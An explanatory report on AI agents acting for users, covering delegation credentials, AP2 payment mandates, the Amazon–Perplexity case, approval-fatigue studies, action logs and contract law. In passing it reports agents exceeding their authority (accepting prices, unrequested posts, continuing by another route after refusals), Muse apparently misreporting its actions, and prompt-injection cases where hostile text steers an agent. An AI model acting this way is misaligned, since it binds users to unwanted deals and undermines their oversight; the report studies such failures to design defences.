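Next, she registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's maker does so in the background. The agent gets a credential with a unique identifier, which can also describe what the agent can and can't do. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as if it were a doctor. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use everything. If the credential had listed the agent's text-only limitation, the portal could have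 asked a person to look at the video.

Finally, Ruth signs a delegation token, which links the other two. It can include a hash of each, which is a short code calculated from the token's text. If anyone alters the text, the code calculated from it changes. The delegation token also sets the scope and an expiry time, and may give an address where others can check whether Ruth has withdrawn her permission.

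Suppose the agent now asks the courier to collect the desk. The courier's system checks Ruth's signature, confirms that the two hashes match genuine credentials from a provider it trusts, and makes sure that the delegation is still valid and covers booking a collection. A stranger who copied Ruth's name from her listing would fail the first check because he couldn't produce her signature. If the courier also uses an agent, Ruth's agent can demand the same proof from it.

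Ruth still has to set the scope, and most people would rather write "Answer questions about the desk, but don't agree a price" than a list of technical permissions. South and colleagues do not trust a language model alone to enforce such an instruction, because plain language is ambiguous and a hostile message may override the instruction. They suggest that a model translate it into formal rules about the data, accounts and tools the agent can use. Ruth would review the rules, and ordinary software would enforce them. They leave testing the translation to future work and acknowledge that a user may miss a subtle mistake in it.

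Formal rules can give the agent access to the listing and keep it out of Ruth's calendar. If the marketplace has a button for accepting offers, the rules can block that too. But even perfectly translated rules can't stop the agent from typing "The desk is yours for £40", because the software that enforces them can't distinguish this from any other reply.

### Buying shoes for less than $100

Payments are easier to control, because software can compare a price with a limit. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, does this using mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. A mandate can be open, containing only the user's limits, or closed, authorising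 a specific order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who says "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". Suppose Ruth says this, and a week later the price falls to $94. Based on the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent repeats its understanding of the task to Ruth, which is to buy this pair of shoes from this shop for less than $100.
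2. A separate approval screen shows her the limits. She confirms them with her fingerprint, and the screen's software signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both have an expiry date and contain a key belonging to her agent, so no other agent can use them.
3. Ruth gets on with her week. When the price drops, the agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout document listing the shoes at $94.
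4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both include a hash of the shop's document, so they are useless for any other order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the company that holds Ruth's card details. This company compares the $94 with her limit and returns a payment token.
6. The agent passes the token and both checkout mandates to the shop, which makes sure that the order hasn't changed and that it fits Ruth's limits.
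7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandates belong to this order, and the payment goes through.
8. The shop signs a receipt for the order and the processor signs one for the payment. The agent receives both, and the card company gets a copy of the payment receipt.

If the agent had tried to pay $104, the card company would have refused. Robb's minimum price gave him no such protection. In AP2, ordinary software must do every check, and the approval screen can't rely on a language model. The specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker". Someone who took over Ruth's agent could perhaps make it buy the shoes at $99 when waiting would have been wiser, but couldn't make it use these mandates to send $900 to their own account.

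Ruth can also set other limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists a total budget, a range of dates and a maximum number of payments, and the *Checkout Mandate* lists the permitted shops and items. The sample payment mandate in AP2's *Agent Authorization* names the payee, its website and the amount. Such details would help against the false deposit request on Ruth's desk. If Tom had an agent whose mandate covered only named payees, it could not pay a stranger, however convincing the message.

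Turning a request into limits can still go wrong. Ruth may have been thinking only of the price of the shoes, but if delivery costs $8 and brings the total from $94 to $102, a $100 payment limit would stop the purchase. She might notice on the approval screen that the limit includes delivery, or she might approve it without reading. A shop that is unsure what she wants can require her to come back and confirm.

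An agent might also use the same open mandate for two different orders. AP2 forbids this unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed, but it relies on the agent to follow the rule, even though the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* (2026) mentions work by Lan and colleagues that adds checks to ensure a mandate works only once, even when several requests arrive together. The protocol proposed in *Provable Authority* would reserve the amount against the user's overall limit before issuing a single-use credential for the transaction.

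The value of the evidence also depends on who signed. Ruth may sign with her own key, but AP2 also allows the company behind her agent to sign for her if the shop and the card company trust it. In that case, the mandates prove only that the company reported Ruth's consent. If she later denies having agreed, the signatures alone can't show whether she or the company is right.

### Identifying agents to websites

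Browsers and bots usually send each website a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software. Sites often use it to block particular bots, but any program can send any name, so South and colleagues consider the string insufficient proof.

A signed web request is much harder to fake. The company behind an agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the site's address and the time, and the site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who copies the agent's name still can't produce the signature without the private key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses this method to let shops recognise genuine agents, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a guide to payment protocols.

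The signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not that Ruth sent it or wants it to buy anything, so a shop may need a mandate as well. The signature does let a site treat bots differently instead of admitting or blocking them all. South and colleagues suggest that sites add an entry for agents to robots.txt, the file that tells bots where they may go. This could send agents to a separate entrance, where they would present their credentials.

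By late 2026, several organisations were standardising different parts of this system. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. Two working groups there, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are continuing the work. OpenAI and Stripe have their own protocol for agent checkouts.

The IETF's token standards contain many of the necessary parts, but developers can combine them in incompatible ways. In April, McGuinness (2026) proposed a common format in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. According to the draft, different kinds of token currently have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom or what type of actor is involved. Two services could both support delegation and still misread each other's records. The draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard, and it was due to expire at the end of October unless renewed.

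### Amazon against Perplexity

Some companies do not want their agents to be identifiable. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in Assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

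Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that threatened its advertising and upselling.

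On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent.

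Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider. In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected the request and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The injunction therefore doesn't stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continues in the lower court.

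Under the hacking law, then, the court treated the user as the one acting when the agent visited Amazon, much as a marketplace does when a token has no `act` line. But the judges said they were not setting up a legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article on his blog, points out in a comment that if users are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might bring claims against them.

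Amazon soon began relying on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who tried to shop through Muse saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law rather than anti-hacking law.

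Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can't see passwords, which are kept in secure storage. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept that a restaurant may not want to take part.

### What identification costs

The comparison with delivery apps is partly fair, because a shop has good reasons to want to know who is placing orders and to keep out abusive bots. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is more about sales than security. If sites can reject any agent that identifies itself, agents that disclose what they are will be the easiest to shut out. A large platform could accept signatures from its own agent and its partners' agents and refuse all others, even those its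 customers had authorised. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the August opinion, thought an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

Developers therefore have a reason to disguise their agents, which makes every agent's messages and orders harder to trust. Goldman argues that websites need the power to fend off attacks but will use any power the law gives them too broadly, so he doesn't expect an easy answer.

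Identifying an agent can also reduce its user's privacy. In the design by South and colleagues, the identity provider helps to verify the agent's credentials, so it could learn that Ruth's agent visited a pharmacy on Monday and a debt adviser on Tuesday. Using a different pseudonym for each service would make her visits harder to link but the system more complicated. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed document from which the agent can reveal only the parts a recipient needs. A pharmacy might learn that Ruth is an adult who has authorised the order, but not her date of birth.

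A permission can also reveal too much about what the user wants. South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal, which would help an honest service direct the agent to the right place. But a seller who learned from the summary that Ruth needed a bed by Friday could charge her more. AP2 reduces this risk by having the agent share with each party only the limits that party has to check. The $100 ceiling for the shoes is in the payment mandate, which goes to the card company and the payment processor. A shop that processes its own payments would also see the ceiling. By then it would have committed to a price of $94, but it could record the ceiling and use it in later sales.

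### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose Ruth accepts these drawbacks and gives her agent a delegation to answer Tom's messages. The agent tells him that she favours the parking plan, but she does not. Her signature is genuine, the token has not expired, and replying to Tom is within the scope. The credentials prove that Ruth allowed the agent to speak for her, but not that it represented her view correctly.

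Mandates work well for buying shoes because Ruth can describe an acceptable purchase in advance, and software can compare the order with her description. It is much harder to write a rule for judging whether "I'm against it" is a fair version of "I'm leaning against it". Ruth could sign the exact sentence she wants Tom to read, but then she needs the agent only to deliver it. A mark showing that an agent is verified could mislead Tom if he thought it meant Ruth had checked the words.

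A broad scope also weakens the evidence of permission. If Ruth's delegation allows her agent to "send email" for a year, it covers the parking plan, the sale of the desk and a letter resigning from her job. Anyone who checks it learns that she trusted the agent with her mailbox, but learns little about whether she authorised a particular promise. Jones and colleagues recommend limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, and South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life. But with narrower permissions, the agent has to ask more often, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

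A hijacked agent poses a similar problem because it still has its genuine credentials. Tom would get valid proof that Ruth's agent had asked for a deposit, even though a stranger had prompted the request. The proof would help him only if the scope excluded requests for money and his software checked the scope. Ruth could withdraw the delegation, but she would have to discover the attack first.

For now, Tom would rarely get any of this proof, although a courier's computer could. When the agent sends an email, it shows its token to Ruth's mail service, but the token does not travel with the message. Many mail services add their own signature, but this confirms only which domain sent the message, not whether Ruth or her agent wrote it. To give Tom proof, the agent would have to attach its delegation to the message, and his mail program would have to check it and show him the result in words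 he understood. Chat apps would need a similar feature.

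## Do approvals, action logs and corrections catch misrepresentation?

A credential can't check what a message says, so Ruth needs other ways to catch her agent's mistakes. Suppose it is Wednesday evening and the street votes on the parking plan on Thursday. Tom has asked what she thinks of it and whether she would take £40 for the desk. Her agent drafts this reply:

> Hi Tom, I'm against the parking plan because it doesn't provide for visitors.
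> £40 for the desk is fine, come and get it on Saturday. Ruth

According to the agent's note, Ruth is only leaning against the plan and wants to know how visitor permits would work. She would happily take £40, but she has told the agent to ask before agreeing a price. She has a chance to catch both problems before the message goes out. After that, she depends on having a record of what the agent sent and being able to correct any errors with Tom.

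### Which messages should wait?

The strictest arrangement requires Ruth's consent for each message. She sees the recipient and the full text, and the agent sends nothing until she agrees. This works only if the agent then sends exactly what she saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard that ties each approval to the exact action and checks again if any detail changes.

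A standing permission, such as the "always allow" setting in the keyboard sale, covers messages that nobody has written yet. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that accepting general terms is too weak a basis for such a permission, and that users must be able to suspend, change or withdraw what they have delegated. Permission to answer Tom about the desk until Saturday would be much safer than permission to answer anyone on any subject.

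Between these two, the agent can send routine messages and hold back risky ones.

| What the message does | Why it should wait | Can software spot it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers or accepts a price | It may commit the user to a deal | Easily if it contains "£40", less easily if it says "yes, that's fine" |
| Gives an address or says who is at home | The recipient can't unlearn it | Easily for a stored address, less easily for "the blue door by the school" |
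| Goes to a new contact | The agent knows little about the person | Easily, from earlier messages |
| Makes a public statement | Many people may read it before the user does | Easily on a public site, but people can also forward private messages |

These rules would hold back Ruth's draft because of the price. Without the second line, the draft would be sent immediately, since it is a private message to a neighbour she already writes to. She could add a rule about opinions, but the software would then have to recognise when a draft contains one.

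Some people already decide how closely to check an agent's work by whom it affects. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets Claude Code do all his own coding without asking for his approval, but checks each review it does of a colleague's work on his behalf.

Permission rules don't help much if they only postpone the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private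 information.

People who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while people who decided on every action blocked 60%. Those who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people who decided on everything | Approved when a model flagged it | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
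| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out the strictest participants, because anyone who chose "never" didn't get a request. This omission can't explain why the rule-setters blocked less overall, since the 40% includes automatic blocks. But Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later than the other groups, and no real money or privacy was at stake. All three groups felt similarly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much of an agent's misbehavior goes unblocked.

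### How carefully do people read requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company measured this with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each session, the firm running the test replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

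Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic reviewer, which stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Real users approve 97% of requests, although most of these are probably harmless.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Perhaps plans more often need changing, or perhaps people read more closely when a request is about something they understand and care about. A message to a neighbour is easier to understand than a computer command, so Ruth might do better than the testers. But the British writers in the drafting experiments left most AI paragraphs about their own political opinions unedited, which is a reason to doubt it.

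Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in everyday work. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. The agents' code may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved.

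People tend to switch off approval requests that are frequent and hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to these requests in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over.

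*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. If an app takes Ruth's tenth quick approval in a row as a sign of trust and offers her "always allow", it may be loosening her controls just when she has stopped reading. Refusing doesn't always stop an agent either. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

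### Requests that show the evidence

An approval request can also leave out the information the user needs to judge it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot see the problem from the request.

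The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmless and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
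| The same information, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With more information, people refused more unsafe actions, but they took longer and also refused a few more harmless ones. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

For Ruth's draft, a similar request would show her own note beside the sentence about parking, so she could see that "leaning against" had become "against". Her agent could also ask her about the opinion and the price separately. Suppose it does neither and tells her that the message includes an agreement on price. She looks for the price, is pleased with £40 and approves the whole text.

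### What belongs in an action log

The message goes out at 18:42. A useful log entry for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Ruth, 30 November: "Answer questions about the desk, but ask me before agreeing a price" |
| Permission relied on | May reply to existing contacts; Ruth approved this text at 18:41, four seconds after it appeared |
| Information used | Desk listing; Tom's message of 18:30; note of 26 November: "Leaning against the parking plan, wants to know how visitor permits would work" |
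| Exact words sent | "Hi Tom, I'm against the parking plan because it doesn't provide for visitors. £40 for the desk is fine, come and get it on Saturday. Ruth" |
| Recipient | Tom, at his usual address |
| Time | 2 December 2026, 18:42 |

Ruth's sent folder would contain only the last three items. From the whole entry, she can see that the note was right, that the agent changed its meaning, and that her instruction covered the desk but not the parking plan. Mateescu's standard for oversight is similar. Users should be able to find out what the model did, under which authority and for what purpose, but they needn't understand how it works.

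The "information used" field is the hardest to fill in. The harness, the program that runs the model, can record which notes it gave the model, but not which ones shaped a particular sentence. Hossain and colleagues deal with a similar problem by linking each file to everything the agent read while making it. This avoids missing a source but may include some that had no influence.

The harness should write the log entry from the requests it carries out, not from the model's account of what happened. The model may invent that account, as Muse apparently did in the columnist's case, and hostile text that misled the agent could also distort it. Hossain and colleagues' recorder therefore captures the actual commands and their effects rather than the agent's description.

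People have reasons to alter logs too. If Ruth gets a better offer for the desk, she might want to delete the line showing that she approved £40. A tamper-evident log would reveal this because each entry includes a hash of the one before, the same kind of short code that links the credentials in a delegation. If she changes Wednesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so an outside service needs to keep a copy of the latest one. Even then, the log can show only that nobody has changed it since that copy was made, not that its entries were true in the first place or that the agent recorded everything it did.

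Good logs also intrude on people's privacy. This one contains Tom's message and address, and after a year it would hold much of what Ruth's friends had written to her, without their consent. Anyone who broke into it would also find her private notes. If Tom asked for proof that she had approved the offer, showing him the full entry would reveal what she had told her agent in confidence.

One compromise is to delete the text of old messages and keep only their hashes. Tom could then produce his copy, and a matching hash would show that it was the message in the log. Because someone could guess a short message by trying likely wordings, the software would have to mix a secret random number into each hash. But Ruth could no longer reread what her agent had said, which is what she needs most if she discovers a mistake months later.

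### Fixing the agent

On Thursday morning Ruth reads the log and finds the sentence about parking. She has to stop the agent from repeating it and correct what Tom now believes.

The note was accurate, so editing it won't stop the agent. She could add the exact sentence she wants people to read, or tell the agent not to discuss the plan. If the note had been wrong, she would have to correct it and any summaries the agent had made from it.

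A correction can also make an agent overstate its user's view. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent their preferences about household energy. One participant opposed social tariffs, which offer cheaper energy to people who struggle with bills, and Fell updated the agent's description of that person to reflect this. In a later test, the agent opposed a proposal that included such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about the proposal.

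The study's main finding, about trust, is that ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well after they had corrected its description of them. A model first wrote each description from a survey the participant had completed. In an interview lasting about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed substantially, the description was changed and the agent tried again.

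Fell then gave people and agents a new set of questions, with mixed agreement between their answers. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but agents never did, and agents expressed strong views more often. One question was about slowing down electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no specific information about people's views on it.

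Participants had not seen these results when they rated their agents. They had mostly seen answers that were good from the start or that they had helped to improve. People also tend to value things they helped to make, and to accept general descriptions as specific to them. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine".

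The study can't show that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group with ready-made agents. It was also very small, and people's views on unfamiliar subjects may change from one week to the next. But it does suggest that Ruth could test her agent better by first answering questions they have never discussed, then looking at its answers. Fell suggests limiting an agent to subjects where it has been shown to match its user.

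### Correcting what people believe

Tom still thinks Ruth has decided against the plan. Even if she can delete the message, he has probably read it. She needs to tell him what was wrong and what she really thinks, preferably before he votes. "Ignore my last message" would leave him unsure whether she meant the desk or the parking plan.

The correction should come from Ruth herself, because Tom may now doubt anything her agent writes. In the keyboard sale, Muse's apology to the buyer was another message Matt Robb had not approved.

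If the agent has told other neighbours the same thing, the log can help Ruth find them. When she corrected a view, a well-designed product would automatically list the earlier messages that relied on the old version and offer to draft a correction to each recipient. On Habermolt, correcting an agent's memory left its earlier opinions unchanged, and few users ever revised an opinion.

No log lists the people Tom has talked to. If he told two neighbours on Wednesday night that Ruth was against the plan, only he can correct them. A correction on Friday would also be too late for anyone who had already voted with her view in mind. This is a good reason to be stricter about messages sent just before a deadline than about those that leave time for a correction.

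### Quotations and guesses

The mistake would have been easier to catch if the agent had marked which views Ruth had stated and which it had inferred, as Andersson and Elmqvist suggest for agents that stand in for colleagues. It could have written, "Ruth wrote last Thursday that she is 'leaning against the parking plan'" for a stated view, and, "Ruth hasn't discussed this with me, but she often complains about parking, so she may support the plan" for an inferred one.

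Ordinary software can check a quotation by searching for the same words in what Ruth wrote, without needing to understand them. The agent could then send quotations about the parking plan without asking her, and hold any other statement about the plan until she approved it. This would provide part of the missing rule about opinions.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. If Tom asked about the plan and the agent replied, "Ruth says she can never find a space", he would probably conclude that she supported it. She might also have changed her mind since saying it, or have said it in confidence. Many useful answers are paraphrases, which are between a quotation and a guess. If the agent marks all of them as guesses, Tom may start to ignore the marks, much as Ruth ignores approval requests.

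The marks would also reveal that an agent was writing. They are better suited to an agent that reports Ruth's views than to one that says "I" in her place. Andersson and Elmqvist have not tested whether such marks help recipients judge a message.

### What current products would miss

The controls from Meta, OpenAI and Apple mostly govern access and actions.

| Control | What it does | What it would miss |
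|---|---|---|
| Muse's approval requests | Ask the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email | A false sentence that the user approves at a glance, or messages under an "always allow" setting |
| Muse's Sentinel | Checks everything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when needed | Probably a permitted message that gets the user's opinion wrong |
| Custom Rules for OpenAI's dots | Block chosen actions or require approval for them | Mistakes that the user didn't foresee |
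| OpenAI's automatic reviewer | Can block agreements and publications that the user didn't authorise | Probably a reply that the user asked for but that misstates their view |
| Apple's new Mac permissions | Make it harder to give an app broad access to files and messages by accident | Anything an agent writes from information the user meant to share |

Apple announced changes to Full Disk Access on macOS on 2 October, after Muse and dots had prompted privacy concerns, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026). Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple to Require More Explicit Action for Full Disk Access on Mac* that users would have to take a more explicit step to grant an app this access.

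In November, a test version of macOS 27.3 split the Device Control and Data Access permission into two options that make it clearer what the user is allowing, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026). On 4 December, Pandey (2026) reported in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that the latest test version also adds Private Folders, which let an app ask for access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk.

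These limits prevent some disclosures, since an agent that can't open Ruth's messages can't quote them to Tom. But the agent may also know less about her views, and could guess more unless it asks her. The limits have little effect on an agent that works outside the Mac, such as a dot on its cloud computer or Muse in Robb's Marketplace account.

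## Is the user bound by what the agent says or agrees to?

If nothing stops Ruth's agent, it tells Tom on Wednesday evening that £40 for the desk is fine and that he can collect it on Saturday. He replies that he'll be there. On Thursday someone offers Ruth £60, and she wonders whether she can still turn Tom down.

The sentence about the parking plan doesn't bind her, because it is an opinion. Even a promise to vote a certain way would not be a contract, because Tom gives nothing in return and neither neighbour means to create a legal obligation. The price could bind her, since an offer and an acceptance are usually enough for a sale.

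### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains that American law recognises this relationship when the principal shows that the agent is to act for them, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. Software can't give legal consent, and it has no money to pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool.

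In *Spirits in the Material World* (1999), the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr discussed three obstacles to making contracts through software: only legal persons can contract, the parties need legal capacity, and they have to agree on the same thing. The first two matter less if Ruth and Tom are the parties and the software only carries their words. The third is harder to overcome because Ruth didn't know about the deal. Common-law courts usually deal with this by asking what a reasonable person in Tom's position would have understood, whatever Ruth was privately thinking.

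Courts and scholars still borrow from agency law because it has long dealt with people bound by words someone else chose. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, points out that one of agency law's main purposes is to protect third parties such as Tom. That part of the law transfers to software fairly well, but the duties an agent owes to the principal are much harder to transfer.

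It can also be unclear who would be whose agent. In one of the earlier paper's examples, a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to find her a cheap flight. The system belongs to the airline, so she is at best the third party. In another, a literary agency uses AI to pitch a new author's book, and the agency itself may be the author's legal agent. But when the coding tool Cursor updates someone's blog, the paper finds no agency relationship, because Cursor writes under the user's name. An avatar agent is most like the Cursor example.

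### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Actual authority is the power an agent gets from what the principal told it. Under the Restatement, this power depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A court could adapt this test to software by asking how a sensible human assistant would have read the same instruction. Ruth told her agent to ask before agreeing a price, so it had no actual authority to sell.

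Matt Robb's case is less clear. Soon after the keyboard sale, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have either overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had. Meta's review of its privacy controls establishes only what the software allowed. A human assistant with standing permission to answer buyers might still have checked before accepting a low offer.

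Apparent authority is the power an agent seems to have because of what the principal led others to believe. If a shop puts someone behind the till, it generally can't tell a customer afterwards that this person wasn't allowed to sell anything. The belief has to come from something the principal did. A stranger's software that claims to act for Ruth has no apparent authority, since she did nothing to support the claim. Her real agent may have it, because she gave it access to her account.

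The doctrine fits a labelled agent better than an avatar agent. If the message names Ruth's AI, Tom can form a belief about what she has allowed it to do. If the message says only "£40 for the desk is fine", he thinks he is dealing with Ruth and has no belief about an agent's authority. A court could still hold Ruth to the agreement without the doctrine, because a reasonable neighbour would take a message from her account as her word.

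Ratification happens when a principal who knows the important facts approves something the agent had no authority to do. If Ruth reads the log and tells Tom "See you on Saturday", or knowingly keeps his £40, she has accepted the sale. With software, the doctrine often adds little, since her message to Tom could itself count as an acceptance. But it matters who sends the message. Muse's apology to Robb's buyer could not ratify the sale, because Robb knew nothing about it at the time.

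### Rules for automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, covers much of this question. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no human knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments describe the person's software as a tool whose acts count as the person's own. The drafters had fixed programs in mind, but they foresaw software that would act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

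The rules on errors in section 10 protect a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. Suppose Tom is buying from Ruth's agent and types £400 when he means £40. The agent accepts at once and gives him no chance to correct the figure. He can escape the deal if he tells Ruth promptly, takes reasonable steps to return anything he received and has not benefited from it. The section gives Ruth no matching right when her own agent types the wrong price.

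Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* follows the same pattern. Section 20 allows contracts between an electronic agent and an individual, or between two electronic agents. Section 21 protects an individual who makes a material error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. These provisions made sense when the electronic agent was a company's website and the individual was a shopper. Now a private seller who uses a personal agent can be in the company's position.

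The newest of these texts is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action, for example through the rules of a platform they both use. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. The sale of Ruth's desk would most likely be attributed to her, even though she didn't know about each step, and she couldn't avoid this just because the result surprised her.

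Attributing an action to the user does not settle its legal consequences. Article 8, which countries may leave out when they adopt the model law, can protect the user in a way that UETA and Ontario's Act do not. Under it, Tom could not rely on an action by Ruth's agent if she could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Does it help when the user's own agent makes the mistake? |
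|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10, on individuals' errors | Someone who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent | No |
| UETA, section 10, on agreed checks | A party who followed an agreed procedure for catching errors when the other party did not | Only if the other party's failure to follow the procedure let the error through |
| Ontario, section 21 | An individual who makes a material error while dealing with another person's electronic agent | No |
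| UNCITRAL, article 8 (optional) | The party whose system did something unexpected | Yes, if both conditions are met |
| Common-law rule on one party's mistake | A party mistaken about the terms of the contract | Usually only if the other party knew of the mistake |

If Ruth's agent sold Tom a £400 desk for £4, article 8 would probably release her. If it sold him a £60 desk for £40, he would have little reason to suspect anything, because sellers often accept less than they hoped for.

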